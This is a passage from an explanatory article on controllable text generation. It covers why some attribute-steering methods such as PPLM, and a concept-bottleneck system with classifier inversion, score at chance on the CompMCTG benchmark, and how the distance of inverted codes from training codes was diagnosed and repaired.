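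The 2024 study found errors, but none that affected the steering. According to the original paper, the team measured toxicity with Perspective API, an outside service, but the released script used a classifier the team had trained. Lorandi and Belz tried both and got closer to the published scores with the classifier. The original paper was also unclear about which results its averages and standard deviations covered, and the team had not released the code for measuring perplexity or variety.

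Despite these problems, the old and new scores typically differed by only a few per cent, and all 31 comparisons between pairs of systems came out the same way. Most scores changed slightly even though the code was the same. Small differences between an original study and a rerun are therefore normal, but a fall from 85 per cent to chance needs a specific explanation.

### A benchmark in which PPLM never beats chance

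*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether control methods can produce combinations of attributes missing from their training data. Its benchmark, CompMCTG, uses four collections of reviews. In the largest, restaurant reviews vary in sentiment (two values), writer's gender (two), cuisine (five) and tense (two), which makes 40 combinations. For each combination, the systems continued each of the 35 PPLM openings ten times.

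The score is the average accuracy over the attributes. If an experiment requests all combinations equally often, a generator that ignores the request gets 50 per cent for each attribute with two values and 20 per cent for cuisine:

(50 + 50 + 20 + 50) / 4 = 42.5 per cent

Zhong and colleagues do not report this figure, and without it a reader might mistake 42 per cent for weak control. The classifiers also make errors, so even a generator that wrote perfect reviews would score only about 84 across the four of them. On real reviews, the gender classifier was right 70.7 per cent of the time and the cuisine classifier 78.0 per cent.

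The next table applies the same calculation to all four collections. The systems had seen every combination in training. Zhong and colleagues retrained Multi CTG, which they call Distributional Lens, on these reviews.

| Collection | Chance | PPLM | FUDGE | Multi CTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, four attributes | 42.5 | 42.4 | 53.9 | 76.1 |
| Amazon, two attributes | 33.3 | 33.1 | 56.5 | 86.6 |
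| Yelp, three attributes | 50.0 | 50.0 | 80.7 | 89.9 |
| Mixed reviews, two attributes | 37.5 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 89.3 |

Multi CTG's scores, from another team with newly trained models, are further evidence that the method works. PPLM scores at chance in every row. FUDGE steers with a classifier that predicts, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have the requested attributes. It scores above chance in every row, but only slightly for the mixed reviews.

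On restaurant reviews, FUDGE fell to 41.7 per cent, slightly below chance, when the requested combination had been absent from training. This failure comes at least partly from how Zhong and colleagues designed its classifier, so it does not show that FUDGE ignores its signal. They gave the classifier one output for each of the 40 combinations, instead of separate outputs for sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, so the output for a missing combination never had a positive example to learn from. A classifier with an output for each attribute value could have combined what it had learned about, say, "positive" and "Mexican".

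A chat model can fail for a similar reason. Zhong and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, a small model from 2023, with requests written as codes such as "cuisine-0" and five example texts to show what the codes meant. On the topic of Amazon reviews, it scored 53.1 per cent when all five examples had the requested attributes. It scored 17.1 per cent on combinations held out of the examples, close to the 16.7 per cent expected by chance with six topics. Five randomly drawn examples cannot cover six topic codes, so the prompt often lacked the information needed to interpret the request. Even the 53.1 per cent is weak evidence that the model used the code, because it could have reached that score by imitating the examples.

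The benchmark also shows how requesting one value more often than another can hide a failure. In its hardest version, the systems trained on only five of the 40 combinations. PPLM's gender score averaged 50.0 per cent over all 40, which is chance, but it was 79.6 per cent on the five training combinations and 45.8 per cent on the other 35. Those two scores alone would suggest that PPLM controls gender successfully but fails on new combinations. Most of the five must have specified the gender that the classifier usually found in PPLM's text, whatever was requested.

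### Could unsuitable settings explain PPLM's scores?

PPLM does better elsewhere. Human annotators found clear gains in the original study, and PPLM scored 73.8 per cent for sentiment in the retest, although the attribute's name may have been in the input. Liu and colleagues got a weaker result when they used PPLM as a baseline for DExperts. On neutral openings, 52.7 per cent of PPLM's texts were positive after a positive request and 39.1 per cent were positive after a negative request, for an average accuracy of 56.8 per cent.

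These tests used different settings. For sentiment, Lorandi and Belz used a step size of 0.1 with three steps per token. Zhong and colleagues also used three steps, but with a step size of 0.03, so each step moved the cache less than a third as far. Lorandi and Belz used 0.03 for topics, but with ten steps. The steering in CompMCTG may therefore have been too weak.

But weak steering alone should leave text that reads much like GPT-2's, and PPLM's text in CompMCTG was badly damaged. Its perplexity was about 300 or more in all four collections, while CTRL's, with the same sampling settings, stayed between 38 and 85. Human judges gave PPLM's fluency an average of 1.1 out of 5, just above the lowest possible score. Something was damaging the text without moving it towards the requested attributes.

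Two other settings may have contributed. The fusion weight was 0.99, compared with 0.9 for sentiment in the retest, which left the unmodified distribution with almost no influence. The program also sampled from the 200 most probable tokens instead of ten, so it could pick much less likely words. Neither setting explains why the disturbance was unrelated to the request, but a poorly trained guiding classifier could, because its gradient would point in an arbitrary direction. PPLM's classifier had to distinguish 40 combinations of restaurant attributes, a much harder task than telling positive from negative. However, FUDGE used a classifier of the same form with the same training settings and achieved some control.

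The cause is still unknown, but a few runs should be enough to find it. Setting the step size to zero, with the same sampling settings, would show whether the steering or the sampling damaged the text. Measuring the guiding classifier's accuracy on real reviews would show whether its gradient could carry useful information. If it could, a run with the retest's step size and fusion weight would show whether the settings caused the failure. Until the cause is known, beating PPLM on CompMCTG is weak evidence for a new method, because any method that follows its control signal at all should beat a baseline that scores at chance.

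## A steering method that fell to chance, traced to its cause

No one has confirmed what caused the DExperts, Multi CTG and PPLM failures. In August 2026, Bing and Shao described a failure in their own system. Because they had built the system, they could measure the control signal on its way to the generator. They found where the signal went wrong and restored control without retraining the generator.

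### Control through a concept code

A concept bottleneck is a layer of a neural network whose values correspond to named properties, such as "positive" or "Mexican food". Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built one into a text generator in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). A user requests sports news by setting the "sport" value to 100 and the other topic values to 0.

Bing and Shao extended the idea to several attributes at once. Their system has three parts:

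- An encoder turns a text into a code, z, with 32 numbers for each attribute. For restaurant reviews, the attributes are sentiment, writer's gender, cuisine and tense. A linear classifier for each attribute reads the label off its 32 numbers.
- An injector uses the code to change the generator's internal state, h, at every layer.
- The generator, a pre-trained language model with a small trained add-on, writes the text.

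In most of their models, the injector computes

h̃ = (1 + s(z)) ⊙ h + b(z)

where s and b are trained networks and ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element. During training, the encoder reads a review, and the generator learns to predict each word of that review from its code and the preceding words.

When the program is used, it has no review to encode and has to make a code from the user's labels alone, such as "negative, female, bar, past". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains why this is a problem. A concept bottleneck learns to predict labels from codes, but nothing in its training defines the code for a given label. Many codes can produce the same label, and they may differ in other information that the rest of the network uses.

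### Classifier inversion

The most direct solution is to search for a code that the classifiers read as the requested labels. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion. The program minimises

Σₐ CE(Wₐ zₐ, cₐ)

where zₐ is the part of the code for attribute a, Wₐ is its classifier, cₐ is the requested label, and CE is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The search starts from the classifier's own weights for the label and takes 50 optimisation steps.

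No finite code minimises this objective, because the search can always reduce the loss by making the code larger. If a linear classifier with two labels scores the requested one higher by m, the loss is ln(1 + e^−m). If m is 2, multiplying the code by four raises it to 8, which increases the requested label's probability from 88 to 99.97 per cent.

Bing and Shao tested the method on the restaurant reviews of CompMCTG, where the chance rate is 42.5 per cent. The table gives accuracy on the 39 attribute combinations that the models had seen in training. (The LLaMA average covers three training runs, and the rest of its row covers one.)

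| Model | Sentiment | Gender | Cuisine | Tense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 50.6 | 41.2 | 19.2 | 61.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355M | 55.4 | 63.6 | 19.8 | 48.7 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1B | 46.2 | 48.3 | 23.5 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 59.0 | 54.5 | 20.6 | 47.3 | 45.3 |

With about 1,500 test texts, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. If the test requested each label about equally often, the averages for GPT-2 Medium and Qwen are too far above 42.5 to be explained by sampling error. The steering method may still influence these two models slightly, but far too little to be useful.

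Five models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters scored between 22.4 and 28.0 per cent on an artificial task with four attributes of four values each, where chance is 25 per cent.

Nothing looked wrong before the models generated text. The training metrics stayed good because training used codes from real reviews, which the generator handled well. The classifiers also predicted the requested labels from the inverted codes, but this was guaranteed because the search had optimised the codes for those same classifiers.

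Sun and colleagues also found that a code can identify the concept in a text without reliably controlling what is generated, though for a different reason. Their generator has unnamed values alongside the named ones. Unless training removed concept information from the unnamed values, the generator could get the topic from them and rely less on the named values. Without this training step, the named values still identified the concept in a text 94 to 99 per cent of the time, but steering success fell from 95 to 69 per cent on Yelp reviews and from 76 to 21 per cent on a task with 14 topics.

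### Finding the fault

Using a code from a real review tests whether the injector and generator work. In GPT-2, the code of one training review with the right labels produced text with 61.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.0 per cent for inverted codes. The generator could use a code, so the fault had to lie in how inversion produced the codes.

Bing and Shao next compared the inverted codes with the codes of 4,000 training reviews. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each number in the training codes, then measured how many standard deviations an inverted code typically lay from the mean. They also measured the average distance from an inverted code to its ten nearest training codes.

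| Model and source of the code | Distance in standard deviations | Distance to nearest training codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, inversion | 3.34 | 17.6 |
| GPT-2, real review | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| GPT-2, predicted average | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| LLaMA, inversion | 3.74 | 10.2 |
| LLaMA, real review | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA, predicted average | 0.60 | 1.7 |

By either measure, inverted codes were about 3 to 7 times as far out as codes that worked. The injector had never received such codes in training, so it had not learned to respond to them sensibly.

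Its response was extreme in LLaMA. Bing and Shao divided the size of the injector's change by the size of the state it was changing:

‖h̃ − h‖ / ‖h‖

For inverted codes, this ratio rose from 3.3 in the first layer to 85 in the last. On average, it was 40 times as high as for real reviews. At a ratio of 85, the original state makes up only about 1 per cent of the result, so little of what the model had computed about the text can remain.

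In GPT-2, the ratio was only 2.7 times as high as for real reviews, but accuracy was just as close to chance, so the size of the disturbance doesn't predict how badly control fails. Bing and Shao don't know why the same kind of displacement affects the two models so differently.

Bing and Shao also checked whether the search had stopped too early. GPT-2 never scored above 47.0 per cent, even with up to 1,000 steps and three step sizes. The shortest search used 50 steps of size 0.01, which can move each number in the code by only about 0.5, or roughly one standard deviation, yet accuracy was still 42.5 per cent. This raises a question about the diagnosis, because the starting point may already lie outside the training distribution. They do not report its distance from that distribution, so it is unclear how much of the displacement comes from the search.

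### Repairing the code

If distance from the training codes causes the failure, keeping the codes closer should restore some control. Bing and Shao added a penalty to the search:

CE(Wₐ zₐ, cₐ) + β · average of ((zₐ − μₐ) / σₐ)²

Here μₐ and σₐ are the means and standard deviations of the training codes, and β sets the penalty's strength. Accuracy rose to about 57 per cent in GPT-2 and 53 per cent in LLaMA. GPT-2's perplexity fell from 132 to around 20.

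This penalty pulls every code towards the average, which might have helped for some other reason, so a second penalty applied only to numbers more than two standard deviations from their mean. It still raised accuracy by about 9 points in both models. This is much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the distances alone, because it shows that reducing the distance improves accuracy.

The best repair did not use the classifiers at all. Bing and Shao trained a small network, g, to predict a review's code from its labels by minimising the average of

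‖g(c) − z‖²

over the training reviews. Squared error is smallest when the prediction is the mean, so g learns the average code for each combination of labels. Training it takes less than a minute, and the rest of the system stays unchanged. The table compares the repairs on combinations seen in training.

| Source of the code | GPT-2, 124M | LLaMA-3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 43.0 | 41.5 |
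| Inversion, with a pull towards the overall average | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| Inversion, with a pull towards the average for each requested label | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| Random draw from a learned distribution of codes for the labels | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| Predicted average code for the labels | 67.7 | 81.7 |

LLaMA's 81.7 per cent is close to the roughly 84 per cent that the benchmark's classifiers score on real reviews. The generator had scored at chance with the same weights and inverted codes. Keeping a code close to the training data is also not enough, since penalised inversion still scored 7 to 29 points below the predicted average.

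Bing and Shao say the average code works better because averaging removes noise. In GPT-2 Medium, the numbers in a code varied more between reviews with the same labels (a standard deviation of 0.43) than between the averages for different label combinations (0.33). Much of a single review's code therefore describes that review's particular wording.

To test this explanation, they averaged the codes of real reviews with the requested labels. In GPT-2, accuracy rose from 61.5 per cent with one review to 63.7 with 64 and 68.1 with 256. The last figure matches the predicted average. But two thirds of the gain came after 64 reviews, when averaging had already removed over 98 per cent of the random variance, so noise removal probably explains only part of the advantage.

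The predicted average also worked for combinations missing from training. On the one combination held out of the 40, it scored 55.2 per cent in GPT-2 and 76.1 per cent in LLaMA. Copying the average code of the most similar combination seen in training scored 46.6 and 66.9 per cent. With GPT-2 Medium, which the published baselines use, the predicted average scored 61.5 per cent, below the strongest baseline's 68.7. That comparison is loose, because Zhong and colleagues average over all 40 choices of the held-out combination, while Bing and Shao used one.

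### Earlier cases of unfamiliar codes

*On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (Xu, Cheung and Cao, 2019) described the same kind of failure in variational autoencoders. One number in a code of 80 predicted the sentiment of a restaurant review about 75 per cent of the time, but changing that number usually failed to produce the desired text. Small changes left the sentiment as it was, and large ones lost the content. A complaint about a pizza without toppings became "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte".

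Larger changes made the new code less probable under the distribution of training codes. Xu and colleagues concluded that the altered codes fell into gaps that the decoder had never learned to handle. Sentiment control worked when they confined the codes to a region that training filled more evenly. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) later found that output quality correlated strongly with the density of such gaps.

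Steering can still work when it moves activations outside the region the model normally encounters. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce, yet steering vectors often work. The distance and direction of the shift must therefore matter too.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives an example of why direction matters. It isolates directions in which a tiny change causes large, erratic changes in behaviour. These directions account for only 1 to 5 per cent of a typical steering vector's squared length. Steering along them alone moved behaviour the wrong way in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the condition.

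### Scores above chance

Inversion seems to do better when the models are trained on half of the 40 combinations, scoring between 48 and 53 per cent on the unseen half. But the scores on the trained half suggest that the unseen half is not free of the distortions that affect a single held-out combination, although Bing and Shao present it that way.

| Model | Seen half | Unseen half | Average of the two |
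|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 40.1 | 48.5 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1B | 34.5 | 50.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 34.8 | 52.8 | 43.8 |

All labels are equally common across the full set of combinations, but not necessarily within each half. Giving most texts the same label can therefore raise a method's score on one half and lower it on the other, as happened with PPLM's gender scores on this benchmark. The averages are close to chance, as we would expect if this explanation is right, so the unseen scores are weak evidence of control.

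The distortion was worse with one held-out combination, "negative, male, American, present". Over five training runs, LLaMA's inverted codes scored 64.2 per cent on it, with a perplexity of almost 1,200. The classifier labelled every text "male", which happened to be right, but only 5 per cent "American".

On Amazon product reviews, inverted codes clearly still gave some control over sentiment. GPT-2 with these codes produced the requested sentiment 72.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with codes from real reviews (71.6 per cent). But it wrote about the requested topic only 20.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 16.7 per cent.

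The other result comes from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model that controlled only the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Inverted codes gave the requested sentiment 50.0 per cent of the time according to one classifier and 91.6 per cent according to another. Bing and Shao attribute the higher figure to the second classifier's tendency to label broken text "positive".

The paper's own breakdown contradicts this. The second classifier agreed with 100 per cent of the positive requests and 83 per cent of the negative ones, whereas a classifier that labelled everything "positive" would have agreed with none of the negative requests. The second classifier's labels carry about 0.45 nats of information about the request, out of a possible 0.69, so the texts must have differed systematically with the request. They were still useless as reviews, with a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 when the codes came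 from real reviews.

### Whether the generator ignored its signal

Inverting the codes changed the output drastically. A model that could write restaurant reviews now began a negative review of a bar with "class class class Class Class Class Kids". "Ignores the signal" is therefore a poor description of the whole system.

The accuracy figures show that the output on the restaurant reviews seldom matched the request, but not whether it varied with the request in some other way. Two requests might produce different kinds of nonsense, which a sentiment classifier would label almost at random. Training a new classifier to guess the request from the generated text could settle this. If it succeeded on texts it had not seen, the generator would be sensitive to the request even though a user could not control it.

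The Yelp result suggests that such a classifier would sometimes succeed. In those cases, the text would depend on the control signal, but the signal would be so strong that the text became too distorted for a reader to follow. Posterior collapse is the opposite problem, since the code makes almost no difference to the text. Strengthening the signal might help after posterior collapse, but it would probably make an overdriven injector worse.

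The diagnosis applies to systems in which an injector, trained on an encoder's codes, changes the generator's internal states. Sun and colleagues' generator is less likely to fail this way because its named values feed directly into the final word scores. Setting "sport" to 100 adds a fixed amount to each word's score, with no later layers to amplify the change.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced the approach for images, avoided extreme values by setting a concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) uses a similar search against a concept classifier for image generation, and *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) uses one for molecule design. The molecule method alters an existing code, which may keep the result closer to familiar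 codes. Bing and Shao tested neither of these two methods.

### Which checks would have caught it

The next table applies several checks to the inverted codes. Nobody ran the comparison with a null signal, so its result is a prediction.

| Check | Result | Reveals the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Training metrics | Healthy to the end | No |
| Classifiers' reading of the code | Requested labels | No |
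| Comparison with a null signal | Probably a large difference | No |
| Variety of word pairs | Higher than with penalised codes (0.50 against about 0.30) | No |
| Accuracy on one held-out combination | 64 per cent in LLaMA | No |
| Accuracy over balanced requests | Close to 42.5 per cent | Yes |
| Perplexity | 132 in GPT-2, against about 20 with penalised codes | Yes |
| Reading twenty outputs | No fluent reviews | Yes |
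| Distance from the training codes | 3 to 7 times that of working codes | Yes |

The variety score is misleading because random words form many different pairs. Perplexity reveals the problem only because this failure damages the text. Measuring the distance works before the model generates any text, but it detects only this one cause.

Swapping signals would reveal the failure only if the experimenter scored the texts for the requested attributes, since the texts themselves would probably differ.

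For the reading test, Bing and Shao had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, check twenty GPT-2 texts from each source of codes for sentiment, cuisine and tense. It could mark a text as not expressing the requested value. Texts from the predicted average codes matched 2.45 of the three attributes on average, and all twenty were fluent. Texts from inverted codes matched 0.80, below the 1.2 expected from random guessing, because many expressed no sentiment or cuisine. The benchmark's classifiers must assign every text a label, so they gave these nonsensical texts the same score as fluent reviews with randomly chosen attributes.
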